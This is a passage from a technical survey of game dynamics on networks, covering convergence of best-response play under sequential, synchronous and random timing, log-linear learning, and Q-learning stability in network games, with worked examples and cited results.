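If either of the first two tests holds, agents who all revise at the same moment still converge to the equilibrium. The third test does not guarantee this. On the complete network of four agents with δ = 0.6, if everyone starts at 0, they all jump to 1, then all drop back to 0, and repeat this cycle forever.

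### One-way and parasitic influence

A one-way ring of three contrarians has no equilibrium with two actions, but it has one with graded actions. Suppose each agent's best response is to contribute 1 minus the contribution of the agent before it. The only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute ½. Bayer and colleagues show that agents may never reach it. If they start at (1, 0, 0) and revise one at a time, every best response is 0 or 1, so nobody contributes ½.

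Two agents can also cycle if one benefits from the other while harming it. In their example, a host produces 1 unit on its own and 2 more for each unit of a parasite's activity, to make up for the damage. The parasite's activity is 1 minus half the host's production, or 0 if that is negative. In equilibrium, the host produces 1.5 and the parasite's activity is 0.25. But if the host starts at 1 and the parasite at 0, and they take turns adjusting, they cycle without reaching equilibrium.

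| Who revises | Host | Parasite |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 |
| Parasite | 1 | 0.5 |
| Host | 2 | 0.5 |
| Parasite | 2 | 0 |
| Host | 1 | 0 |

Both cycles disappear if influence is slightly weaker. Bayer and colleagues prove that there is a single equilibrium if the matrix of the influence weights' absolute values has a spectral radius below 1. They also prove that agents who revise one at a time then converge to this equilibrium in any order, provided that nobody stops revising. Under the same condition, we can choose units for the agents' actions so that everyone else's combined influence on an agent is weaker than the agent's influence on its own payoff. In these units, the largest distance between any agent's action and its equilibrium value shrinks each time everyone has revised.

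The radius is exactly 1 in both examples. If each agent on the ring subtracts only 0.9 times its predecessor's contribution, the radius is 0.9 and the agents approach 0.526 each. If the host adds 1.5 per unit of parasite activity instead of 2, the radius is about 0.87 and the pair settles at 1.43 and 0.29. Networks without loops have a radius of zero, so they always meet the condition.

This test ignores signs, so it cannot distinguish efforts that replace each other from efforts that reinforce each other. The complete network of four agents with δ = 0.6 has only one equilibrium but fails the test, with a spectral radius of 1.8. On one-way and parasitic networks that fail, however, knowing that an equilibrium exists does little to predict what agents will do, and Bayer and colleagues conclude that equilibrium analysis is less informative there.

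### How long agents take to settle

Even when agents are sure to reach an equilibrium, they may take a long time. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (Misiak and Dziubiński, 2026) studies the game in which efforts replace each other, with one randomly chosen agent revising at a time. A round is as many revisions as there are agents. Let m = 1 − δ|λ|, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the network among the contributors. Near a stable equilibrium in a large network, the distance to it eventually shrinks at least as fast as e^(−m) per round. At this rate, the distance halves in about 7 rounds if m is 0.1 and in about 69 if m is 0.01.

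The eigenvalues of the whole network are not enough to predict the speed of convergence. A star of five agents has the same eigenvalues as a ring of four plus an agent with no links. Misiak and Dziubiński find that convergence slows sharply on the ring as δ approaches ½, but not on the star. All four agents on the ring contribute until δ reaches ½, and the ring's smallest eigenvalue is −2, so m approaches zero. On the star, the centre stops contributing once δ reaches ¼, and the remaining contributors have no links to each other.

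Agents can also spend a long time near an outcome that is not an equilibrium. Suppose five agents are in a line with δ = 0.99, and the second and fourth start at 1 and the others at 0. At first, the middle agent's neighbours contribute enough to keep it at 0, and the pairs on either side slowly move towards contributions of 0.5025 per agent. Once the pairs have nearly settled, the neighbours' contributions no longer reduce the middle agent's target to 0 but to about 0.005, so it begins to contribute. This sets off further changes until the first, third and fifth agents contribute 1 each and the other two nothing. Misiak and Dziubiński call such an event a reshuffle. Someone who stops a simulation when actions are changing only slightly could mistake the earlier pause for an equilibrium.

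Strong influence also increases the number of possible outcomes. On a line of n agents with δ between about 0.618 and 1, the contributors in a stable equilibrium are single agents or pairs, separated by agents who contribute nothing. The number of such equilibria grows roughly as 1.2365ⁿ, so adding ten agents multiplies it by about eight.

### Very large networks

If agents influence each other weakly enough, we can predict an agent's action from its surroundings alone. Neuman and Tuschmann (2026), in *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs*, consider networks that may have infinitely many agents, as long as each has finitely many neighbours. Agents respond to the average of their neighbours' actions, and payoffs may depend on random events over time. The main condition is that when this average changes, an agent's best response changes by at most r times as much, where r is less than 1.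 The game then has exactly one equilibrium, because if agents best respond to each of two different outcomes, the largest difference between the resulting outcomes is at most r times what it was before.

The network matters much less when agents respond to the average of their neighbours' actions instead of the sum. If every agent plays 1 plus 0.6 times its neighbours' average, everyone plays 2.5 in equilibrium on any network where each agent has a neighbour. This includes the star of thirteen and the complete network of ten, neither of which had an equilibrium when agents responded to the sum. The links then affect actions only if agents differ in other ways, for instance in what they would do alone.

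A change k links away from an agent passes through k responses to reach it, so its effect shrinks by a factor of rᵏ. Neuman and Tuschmann prove that if actions are at most 1 in size, solving the game only for agents within k links of an agent gives that agent's action to within 2rᵏ. With r = 0.6, ten links are enough for an error of about 0.012, while r = 0.9 requires 49 links for similar accuracy. If the random influences on different agents are independent, the correlation between agents' actions also falls exponentially with distance. If the neighbourhoods of typical agents settle into a fixed pattern as a network grows, the equilibrium actions do too.

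Strong influence can make distant agents matter. Suppose a large ring has an even number of agents, and each contributes 0.6 less for every unit a neighbour contributes. A change in the neighbours' average contribution then changes the best response by up to 1.2 times as much, so the condition fails. In one equilibrium, the odd-numbered agents contribute 1 and the others nothing, and in another the roles are reversed. Both equilibria arise from the same payoff functions, so we cannot tell whether an agent contributes even if we know every agent's payoff function.

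## Will agents who adjust step by step reach a stable outcome?

When agents have two actions, the order in which they revise can decide whether they reach an equilibrium. Suppose two linked conformers have no biases and start on opposite actions. If one revises first, it copies its neighbour and the two agree from then on. If they always revise at the same time, they swap actions each time and never agree.

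Best-response dynamics avoid this problem because agents move one at a time. In the version that Vanelli and colleagues describe, one randomly chosen agent revises its action at each step, and every agent has some chance of being chosen. We also assume that an indifferent agent keeps its current action, so every switch raises the payoff of the agent who makes it.

### One agent at a time

On a mutual network, the potential not only ensures that play stops at a pure equilibrium but also limits how long this takes. Suppose there are m links, each with weight +1 or −1, and no biases. If we call a positive link satisfied when its two agents match and a negative link satisfied when they differ, the potential is

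Φ = m − 2 × (number of unsatisfied links)

When an agent makes an improving switch, all its links reverse status, and most of them were unsatisfied. Each switch therefore reduces the number of unsatisfied links by at least one, as it did for contrarians choosing colours. The agents make at most m switches, whatever order they move in. If every agent has an even number of neighbours, each switch reduces the number of unsatisfied links by at least two, so the limit is m/2.

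Biases can lengthen the process only by a limited amount. An agent with k neighbours faces a total influence between −k and k, so any bias larger than k + 1 has the same effect as k + 1. We can round smaller biases to whole numbers without changing when the agent wants to switch. Each switch still raises the potential by at least 2, while the biases widen the potential's range by at most 2(k + 1) per agent. For n agents with m links, this gives a limit of 3m + n switches. Thirty agents with 60 links therefore settle within 210 switches, whatever their biases.

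The typical number of switches before agents settle depends on the shape of the network and on the agents' type. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (Xia, McAvoy and Su, 2025) considers a line of 50 agents with actions A and B. If each is a conformer who plays A when more than 37% of its neighbours do, there are only two equilibria, and one action must spread along the whole line. If each is a contrarian with the same threshold, there are 1,221,537 equilibria, so a few switches are usually enough to reach one. In simulations on 20 real networks of 16 to 39 members, conformers took longer to settle in networks where members were more links apart on average (a correlation of 0.87), while contrarians settled sooner in such networks (−0.48).

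### When some links matter far more than others

These limits depend on all links having equal strength. When strengths differ, a switch may raise the potential by only a tiny fraction of its range, so the process can take exponentially many steps.

Computer scientists study this as local search for a maximum cut. A cut divides the agents into two sides, and its value is the total weight of the links between them. For contrarians without biases, the potential rises with the cut's value, so each improving switch moves one agent to the other side and increases that value. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy, 2026) summarises how the worst case depends on the number of neighbours.

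| Most neighbours any agent has | Worst case for n contrarians with arbitrary weights |
|---|---|
| 3 | The number of switches grows at most in proportion to n² |
| 4 | On some networks, every order of switches is exponentially long |
| 5 | As with 4, and finding an equilibrium by any method is PLS-complete |

It is still not known whether the problem is already PLS-complete with four neighbours. *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (Michel and Scott, 2023) gives a simpler construction of networks on which the number of switches is exponential in n, whichever agent moves at each step. But on trees with two actions, the number of switches grows at most in proportion to n², however unequal the weights.

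Even that guarantee fails when agents have more actions. Heimann and colleagues construct a line of 2n + 1 agents with five actions each, in which both agents on a link always earn the same payoff from it. From one starting outcome, the agents make exactly 2ⁿ⁺³ − 7 switches before they settle. That is 8,185 switches with 21 agents and more than eight million with 41. At every stage, only one agent has an improving switch and only one action improves its payoff, so letting agents move in a different order cannot shorten the process. The delay comes from how the agents search, since a computer could find an equilibrium of the same line quickly by passing tables from one end to the other.

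Such examples need finely tuned weights. If we change each weight slightly at random, very long runs become unlikely. The potential has a limited range, so almost every switch in a very long run must bring a tiny gain. *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that random changes make a long sequence of tiny gains improbable. It bounds the number of switches by φ·n^(O(√log n)) for any network, where φ is larger when the random changes are smaller. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. For complete networks, *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018) proves a bound proportional to φ·n^7.83. *Settling the complexity of local max-cut (almost) completely* (2010) shows that the number of switches is also probably polynomial when no agent has more than about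 log n neighbours.

Real influence weights are rarely tuned to several decimal places, so these results are a better guide to ordinary networks than the worst case is. They apply to agents who switch one at a time. But Michel and Scott found a network on which a search that can switch three agents at once still takes more than polynomial time after random changes to the weights.

### Everyone at once

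Synchronous updating can produce cycles even when all agents are of the same type. *Using Synchronous Boolean Networks to Model Several Phenomena of Collective Behavior* describes a case in which all agents are contrarians and start on the same action. They all switch together and then all switch back, provided that no agent's bias outweighs the influence of its neighbours.

Goles and Olivos proved in 1981 that synchronous play on a mutual network always ends in a fixed point or a two-step cycle, for any weights and biases. *Bifurcations in Boolean Networks* (2011) gives an English version of their proof. A one-way network can have longer cycles. On a one-way ring of five conformers, a single +1 moves one place each round and returns to its starting place after five rounds.

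We cannot prove this theorem with the ordinary potential, because the potential may fall when several agents revise at the same time. Suppose all agents on a star with three tips are conformers. The centre and one tip play −1, and the other two tips play +1. After everyone revises at once, the centre plays +1 and all the tips play −1, so the potential drops from −1 to −3.

A function that compares two successive rounds does work. If xᵢ(t) is agent i's action in round t, let

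E(t) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢ(t)xⱼ(t−1) + Σᵢ hᵢ[xᵢ(t) + xᵢ(t−1)]

Because wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, the change from one round to the next is

E(t+1) − E(t) = Σᵢ [xᵢ(t+1) − xᵢ(t−1)] × [hᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t)]

The second bracket is the sum that determines agent i's choice in round t + 1, so xᵢ(t+1) has the same sign as that sum. The agent's term is therefore zero if its action is the same as two rounds earlier, and positive otherwise. E keeps rising until all agents repeat their actions from two rounds before, which must happen eventually because there are finitely many outcomes. The same argument covers agents who keep their action when indifferent, because they behave as if they placed a tiny positive weight on themselves.

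We can also replace each agent with two copies, one for odd rounds and one for even rounds, with links only between odd copies and even copies. Synchronous play on the original network is then best-response play on the doubled network, with the two sides taking turns, and E is the potential of the doubled network. When the copies stop changing their actions, the original agents are at an equilibrium if every agent's two copies have the same action, and in a two-step cycle otherwise.

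The argument still partly holds when one agent with an arbitrary rule is added, such as a contrarian among conformers. *Majority dynamics with one nonconformist* (2016) proves that, after enough rounds, all the other agents follow a two-step pattern, except possibly certain neighbours of the exceptional agent. Without the exceptional agent's support, these neighbours are exactly one supporter short of their threshold, so its action determines theirs.

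### Inertia and taking turns

Making agents reluctant to change stops the swapping in some networks but not in others. In *Dynamical stability of threshold networks over undirected signed graphs*, Goles, Montealegre and colleagues (2023) study mutual networks whose links have weight +1 or −1, and let agents count their own current action as if it were another neighbour's. Two conformers with opposite actions then no longer swap, because each sees one vote for each action. But four conformers whose actions alternate around a ring still do, because each agent's two neighbours outvote it.

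Their results give an exact test of whether synchronous play always stops when agents have this inertia. Take any group of k agents with ℓ links among them. Let r be the smallest number of links whose deletion lets the group divide into two sides, with positive links only between the sides and negative links only within them. If ℓ − 2r is less than k for every group, play always stops, whatever whole-number biases the agents have. If any group fails this test, a two-step cycle exists for some biases. A ring of four conformers fails, since ℓ = 4, r = 0 and k = 4. A triangle of conformers passes, since ℓ = 3, r = 1 and k = 3, so ℓ − 2r = 1.

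Agents can stop adjusting without reaching an equilibrium. With inertia, the two opposed conformers keep their actions even though either would gain by switching, so inertia replaces their cycle with permanent disagreement.

Taking turns is more reliable. If no two agents who revise together are linked, none of their moves changes another's best choice, and the potential rises as if they had moved one at a time. On a ring with an even number of agents, the odd-numbered and even-numbered agents can alternate. A fixed schedule that lets neighbours move together can do worse than full synchrony. Goles and colleagues cite a ring of agents who always switch when their neighbours are evenly split. There, a repeating schedule produces cycles whose length grows faster than any power of the number of agents.

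### Random timing

Agents can reach a stable outcome even if they sometimes move simultaneously, as long as they also sometimes move separately. Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016), in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, proved that a network will reach an equilibrium with probability one if all its agents are conformers or all are contrarians. The result holds for every network topology and every distribution of thresholds, whether agents revise one at a time or updating is partly synchronous, so that several may revise together.

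"Every topology" means every pattern of links, but not every direction of influence, since the one-way ring of three contrarians has no equilibrium to reach. The result also doesn't cover agents who all update at once, as the two swapping conformers show.

The potential explains why agents still reach an equilibrium when some of them revise at the same time, provided links are mutual and count equally. From any outcome, at most 3m + n single switches lead to an equilibrium. If each dissatisfied agent always has some fixed chance of revising alone, such a run of single switches eventually happens, and nobody leaves the equilibrium afterwards. Suppose each of the two opposed conformers revises with probability ½ in each round. They agree as soon as exactly one of them revises, which takes two rounds on average. If each revises with probability 0.9, it takes between five and six rounds on average.

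Ramazi and colleagues conclude that irregular networks, varied thresholds and partial synchrony are not enough to keep agents from settling. When agents never settle, there must be another cause, such as imitation of successful neighbours or a mixture of conformers and contrarians. Such a mixture can prevent an equilibrium from existing, as in matching pennies, or keep agents from reaching one that does exist, as with the seven conformers who never agree.

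### Timing that follows no known pattern

We may not be able to count on agents having a chance to move alone. In a computer network, delays may not follow any known probabilities. Jaggard, Schapira and Wright (2009), in *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics*, therefore ask whether agents settle under every "fair" schedule. Under a fair schedule, any set of agents may revise at each step, but every agent keeps getting turns to revise.

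If a game has two or more pure equilibria and each agent always has exactly one best response, some fair schedule keeps the agents from ever settling. The result also covers agents who respond to a limited number of past rounds, provided they ignore their own past actions.

*Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues, 2017) shows how to construct such a schedule when a game has two different equilibria. An outcome is committed if every fair schedule leads from it to the same equilibrium. If two committed outcomes differ only in one agent's action, they must lead to the same equilibrium, because letting that agent revise first makes them identical. Changing one agent's action at a time turns one equilibrium into the other. If every outcome along the way were committed, both ends would lead to the same equilibrium, which is impossible because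 each end is an equilibrium and leads only to itself. So at least one outcome is uncommitted. A similar argument shows that, from any uncommitted outcome, a schedule can give any chosen agent its turn and end at another uncommitted outcome. Repeating this endlessly for each agent in turn produces a fair schedule that never reaches an equilibrium.

For example, consider four agents who all influence each other, where each plays +1 if at least one of the others does and −1 otherwise. Everyone playing +1 and everyone playing −1 are both equilibria.

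| Step | Who revises | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | 4 and 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The single +1 passes from agent to agent forever. If agent 2 had revised alone in the first step, two agents would have played +1 and everyone would eventually have joined them. The cycle also depends on each agent going two steps in a row without revising. With n agents following this rule, play always settles if everyone revises at least once in every r steps and r is less than n − 1.

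The theorem and the result of Ramazi and colleagues can both apply to the same network of conformers, because a schedule that prevents agreement may exist and yet have probability zero when timing is random. A designer who can add random delays need not worry much about such schedules, but one who must guarantee convergence under any delays cannot rely on best responses alone if there are several equilibria. The theorem does not cover agents who keep their current action when indifferent, because their response depends on that action.

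Random timing helps only if the agents' responses lead towards an equilibrium. The 2009 paper gives a game with three actions and two equilibria. With ten agents, only 42 of the 59,049 possible starting outcomes can lead to either equilibrium. Checking whether a system settles under every fair schedule is PSPACE-complete in general, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

### What deliberate noise does

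Agents who always best respond stay at the first strict equilibrium they reach, even if another has a higher potential. In 1993, Lawrence Blume studied a rule, now called log-linear learning, that lets them leave. One randomly chosen agent revises at a time and plays each action with probability proportional to e^(β × payoff). In the two-action model, if s is the bracketed sum that decides a best response, the agent plays +1 with probability

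1 / (1 + e^(−2βs))

When β is zero, the agent chooses between the two actions with equal probability, and when β is very large, it almost always plays its best response. With s = 1, it plays +1 with probability 88% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 2.

Under this rule the agents never stop changing their actions, but on a mutual network the long-run share of time they spend in outcome x is proportional to e^(βΦ(x)). Suppose outcomes x and y differ only in agent i's action. When i revises, the probability of moving from x to y divided by the probability of moving from y to x is e^(βg), where g is i's payoff gain from moving to y. This gain equals Φ(y) − Φ(x), so with the stated shares, moves from x to y are as frequent as moves back, and the shares stay constant. As β grows, the agents spend nearly all their time at the outcomes with the highest potential.

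Small biases can thus decide which equilibrium prevails. Suppose ten conformers each have a bias of 0.1 towards +1. Under best responses, universal −1 is just as permanent as universal +1. But universal −1 has a potential that is lower by 2, so the agents spend about 7.4 times as long in universal +1 as in universal −1 at β = 1, and about 55 times as long at β = 2.

Those ratios are the same on every mutual network, but the time agents take to approach them varies. Suppose ten conformers without biases start in agreement. On a ring, the first switch lowers the potential by 4, and the change can then spread from each agent to the next without lowering it further. If all ten are linked to each other, they must pass through an even split to reach the opposite agreement, and the potential there is 50 lower than at agreement. At β = 1, the agents on the ring agree completely only about 53% of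 the time and change sides fairly often. On the complete network, they agree almost all the time and are evenly split for only about 2 parts in 10²⁰ of the time, so in practice they never change sides.

For contrarians, the outcome with the highest potential is a maximum cut. Finding one is NP-hard, so noise cannot lead agents to the best outcome quickly on every network. With less noise, agents are more likely to stay at that outcome once they reach it, but they also take longer to leave others.

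Timing also matters under this rule. Two unbiased conformers who revise one at a time agree 88% of the time at β = 1. If they always revise together, each makes a noisy copy of the other's last action, and in the long run they agree only half the time, whatever the value of β. Adding noise to agents' choices therefore does not substitute for randomizing who moves, a distinction that also matters when experimenters place noisy bots among human players.

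## Do learning algorithms settle down when many agents share a network?

Agents who best respond know what each action would earn against their neighbours' current actions. Learning agents have to estimate this from experience while their neighbours are learning too. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm for the purpose, an agent keeps a score Qᵢ for each action i and updates it every round:

Qᵢ ← (1 − α)Qᵢ + α × (payoff of action i)

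The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower rate gives the agent a longer memory. The agent then plays each action i with probability proportional to e^(Qᵢ/T), where Qᵢ is the action's remembered score and T is the agent's exploration rate. A higher T makes choices more random. This is the log-linear rule with remembered scores in place of current payoffs and 1/T in place of β.

Unlike agents in log-linear learning, Q-learners all revise in every round. To simplify, most of the theory assumes that agents observe the average payoff of every action, including those they did not play, and that they adjust in such small steps that their probabilities of choosing each action change continuously.

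### The equilibrium that exploring agents can reach

An agent that explores plays every action some of the time, so Q-learners cannot settle at a pure equilibrium. They can settle at a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent plays action i with probability proportional to e^(rᵢ/T), where rᵢ is the action's average payoff given the other agents' probabilities. Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium for every positive T. As T falls to zero, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria, and as T rises, they move towards playing every action with equal probability. The table shows an agent with two actions, one of which earns 1 point more than the other.

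| Exploration rate T | How often it plays the better action | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 55% | 0.45 |

*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact formula for how much an agent could gain by leaving a quantal response equilibrium. The gain is at most about 0.28T with two actions or 0.46T with three, where T is the agent's exploration rate. If every agent plays all its actions equally often, the gain is zero, so the outcome is also a Nash equilibrium.

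Exploration can also destroy coordination. Suppose two linked conformers earn 1 for matching and −1 for differing. At an exploration rate of T = 0.5, they have three quantal response equilibria: both play +1 about 98% of the time, both play −1 about 98% of the time, or both choose each action with equal probability. Once T reaches 1, only the third remains. For unbiased conformers on a larger network with equal links, this happens when T reaches the network's spectral radius, which is 2 on a ring and 49 on a complete network of 50. Above that level, the agents' behavior is predictable because they all choose at random instead of coordinating.

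### More agents or more neighbours?

Early results suggested that learning becomes unstable as the number of agents grows. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, drew payoffs at random and let agents learn by a close relative of Q-learning. When agents' interests conflicted and exploration was low, their probabilities of choosing each action often moved in cycles or chaotically. In some chaotic runs, the probability of a single action varied by a factor of up to 10²⁰. When interests were aligned, low exploration left several possible resting points. Adding agents widened the range of parameters that produced each of these behaviors.

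If payoffs are unrelated and each of p agents has many actions, their analysis implies that learning settles only if T exceeds √(e(p − 1)). T is measured in units where an action's average payoff against evenly mixed opponents typically has a magnitude of about 1. The threshold is 1.6 for two agents, 3.3 for five and 11.5 for fifty.

In this model, every agent's payoff depends on what everyone else does, so the model cannot separate the effect of having more agents from the effect of having more neighbours. Sanders and colleagues could simulate only two to five agents, because ten agents with ten actions each would need a hundred billion payoff entries.

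Hussain and colleagues studied pairwise games on networks and gave a condition for convergence that depends on how much linked agents' interests agree. For each link, we add the two agents' payoffs for every pair of actions, put the totals in a matrix, and take its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The payoff alignment is the largest of these norms over all links. It is zero if, on every link, one agent's gain is always the other's loss.

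For example, suppose linked agents play rock-paper-scissors, where the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. In a tie, one agent gains 0.5 and the other loses 0.3. The two agents' payoffs add up to 0 when one wins and 0.2 when they tie, so the alignment is 0.2.

If every link carries the same game, learning converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium from any starting point whenever

T > payoff alignment × spectral radius

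This version comes from *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025). The table shows the exploration rate it requires when the alignment is 0.2.

| Network | 50 agents | 500 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Star | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Complete | 9.8 | 99.8 |

The proof treats exploration as a bonus for randomising. A quantal response equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of an adjusted game in which each agent also earns −T Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ, where xᵢ is the probability that it plays action i. The bonus makes each agent's payoff bend downwards, with curvature of at least T, as its own probabilities change. Influence between agents can offset this curvature, but only through the interests they share, because opposed interests cancel when we add the agents' payoffs. The offset is at most the alignment times the spectral radius. If T exceeds this limit, the adjusted game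 has only one equilibrium and learning leads to it. The tests for a single equilibrium in games with graded actions make a similar comparison.

The constant in the 2024 paper is half as large, which gives 0.2 for the ring and 4.9 for the complete network of 50. The later proof uses the larger constant because it allows for either agent on a link receiving either set of payoffs. The smaller figures are also valid for this version of rock-paper-scissors, since the table of totals is the same from both ends of a link.

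The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Two conformers have an alignment of 4 and a spectral radius of 1, so the condition requires T above 4, but they have a single equilibrium whenever T is at least 1. Below T = 1 there are several equilibria, and the conformers still settle in one of them because Q-learning converges in games with a potential.

In simulations, Hussain and colleagues found that the exploration needed for learning to settle down on a ring did not change as they added agents. On a complete network it grew in proportion to the number of agents, and on a star it grew more slowly. In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2024), Hussain and Belardinelli reached a similar conclusion for random payoffs of the kind Sanders and colleagues used. If every agent has the same number of neighbours and many actions, stability depends on the number of neighbours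 and not on the total number of agents.

The density of links matters less in some other games. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) studies agents who control continuous quantities and improve their policies by following estimated gradients. Learning reached similar accuracy whether agents were linked with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

### Experiments on random networks

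Leonte and colleagues tested Q-learning on random networks with up to 250 agents. They used three games:

- **Sato game:** the version of rock-paper-scissors with an alignment of 0.2.
- **Shapley game:** a three-action game with an alignment of 2. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that a simple learning rule can fail to settle in a game of this kind.
- **Conflict game:** a contest with different random payoffs on each link, which the theorem does not cover.

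Each run lasted 4,000 rounds and used a learning rate of 0.1. A run counted as converged if the agents' probabilities had almost stopped changing over the last 300 rounds. The convergence boundary was the lowest exploration rate at which all 50 runs converged.

In the Sato game with a link probability of 0.05, the boundary stayed below 2 even with more than 150 agents. With a link probability of 0.75, learning could fail with as few as 25 agents. Each agent in that smaller network has more neighbours, 18 on average compared with about 7.5 in a sparse network of 150. The conflict game showed the same pattern, though with a less regular boundary.

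To apply the theorem to a random network, we need a limit on its spectral radius. For N agents linked with probability p, Leonte and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the radius is at most

(N − 1)p + √(2(N − 1)p(1 − p) ln(2N/ε)) + ⅔ ln(2N/ε)

With 150 agents, a link probability of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the three terms are 7.45, 11.10 and 5.80, which sum to 24.35. Multiplying by the alignment of 0.2 gives a required exploration rate of about 4.9, more than twice the simulated boundary. Most of the gap comes from the allowance for unusual networks. A typical network of this kind has a spectral radius of about 8.4, which requires an exploration rate of only 1.7 under the same condition.

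The paper's Theorem 1 leaves out the alignment and requires T to exceed the limit on the radius alone, which would be 24.35 here. The proof relies on Lemma 1, which includes the alignment, so the theorem should include it too. The omission makes the requirement too strict in the Sato game and too weak in the Shapley game, where it is half of what the lemma supports.

The bound is loose, but it shows why sparse networks can be large. If the number of agents rises from 150 to 15,000 while the average number of neighbours stays at 7.45, the required rate rises only from 4.9 to about 6.1. On a complete network, it would rise from about 30 to 3,000.

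The experiments have two limitations. In the Sato and Shapley games, playing all three actions equally often is an equilibrium at every exploration rate, so these games cannot show how much accuracy agents lose by exploring more. The convergence test might also misclassify slow runs, because Sanders and colleagues saw play that looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled.

Agents may not all need the same exploration rate. Leonte and colleagues found that, in networks made up of communities, agents in the sparsely linked ones varied their behaviour less at the end of a run, which suggests that they could explore less than others. To find suitable rates, Hussain and colleagues propose a coordinator that starts with rates high enough for convergence, lowers the rate of whichever agent has the most to gain by deviating, and stops when learning no longer settles. In 500 random games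 on rings of 15 agents, this method brought play closer to a Nash equilibrium.

### Networks where one agent's gain is another's loss

If every link carries a zero-sum game, the alignment is zero and any positive exploration rate is enough for learning to settle down, whatever the network. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, prove this for all pairwise games in which the agents' payoffs add up to zero across the network, possibly after rescaling. Such a network can have many Nash equilibria with different payoffs, but it has only one quantal response equilibrium for given exploration rates.

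The proof tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agents' current probabilities are from the equilibrium. The effects of the payoffs on this distance cancel, leaving only the effect of exploration. If all agents have the same exploration rate T, the distance at least halves every 0.69/T units of time, however many agents there are. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) extends the convergence result to a broader class called weighted monotone games.

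Q-learning is guaranteed to settle only if every agent explores. Leonardos and colleagues give networks in which play cycles forever if some agents don't explore. If nobody explores, Q-learning becomes replicator dynamics. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) reports that this process never settles in these networks if they have an equilibrium in which everyone uses all their actions.

The guarantee also assumes that agents learn in very small steps. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, agents who update at the same time with a learning rate of 0.1 settle on playing heads and tails with equal probability only if the exploration rate T is above about 0.23. With a learning rate of 0.01, T must be above about 0.07. At lower exploration rates, agents overshoot, and small departures from the equilibrium grow.

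If a game is not pairwise, zero-sum payoffs do not guarantee that learning settles down. We can make any game zero-sum by adding an agent who has no choices and whose payoff cancels the total of the others' payoffs, and this does not change how the others learn. Consistent with this, Sanders and colleagues found chaos over a range of exploration rates in zero-sum games with three or more agents.

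### Why no simple rule always finds a Nash equilibrium

The difficulties extend beyond Q-learning. A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustment does not depend on the other agents' payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove that when agents adjust smoothly to everyone's current action probabilities, no uncoupled rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

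One of their examples is a one-way ring of three contrarians, each of whom wants to differ from the next. In the only equilibrium, all three play their two actions with equal probability. Suppose agent 3, who wants to differ from agent 1, values success slightly more with one action than with the other. Agent 3 is then indifferent between its actions only if agent 1 plays +1 with some probability y other than ½. In the new equilibrium agent 1 does this, while the others still play both actions with equal probability. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must keep agent 1 at y in this altered game.

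But agent 1's payoffs have not changed, and an uncoupled rule cannot respond to a change in agent 3's. Agent 1 must therefore also stay at y in the original game when the others play ½, even though y is a mistake there. The same holds for the other two agents, so none of them corrects its own drift. As a result, the growth rates of small disturbances near the equilibrium add up to zero. They cannot all be negative, so the equilibrium cannot attract nearby play in the way the theorem requires.

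Q-learning avoids the problem because exploration pulls each agent back towards equal probabilities, which supplies the missing correction. If an agent gains 1 for differing and loses 1 for matching, play on this ring settles on equal probabilities when the exploration rate T is above 0.5 and cycles when it is below. Exploration also changes the equilibrium, so when payoffs are slightly unequal, the agents settle near the Nash equilibrium but not at it.

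In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that uncoupled agents who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium with probability one in any game where such an equilibrium exists.

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on continuous learning rules that use no randomness and no memory beyond agents' current mixed strategies. The limit applies even if agents know each other's payoffs. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the Nash equilibria form a closed loop in the space of all mixed strategies. The loop has a hole that the space lacks, so no such rule can bring play onto the loop from every starting point while keeping nearby play close to it. For some games, the result also rules out convergence to approximate equilibria, in which agents could gain up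 to about 0.09 by switching strategies, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

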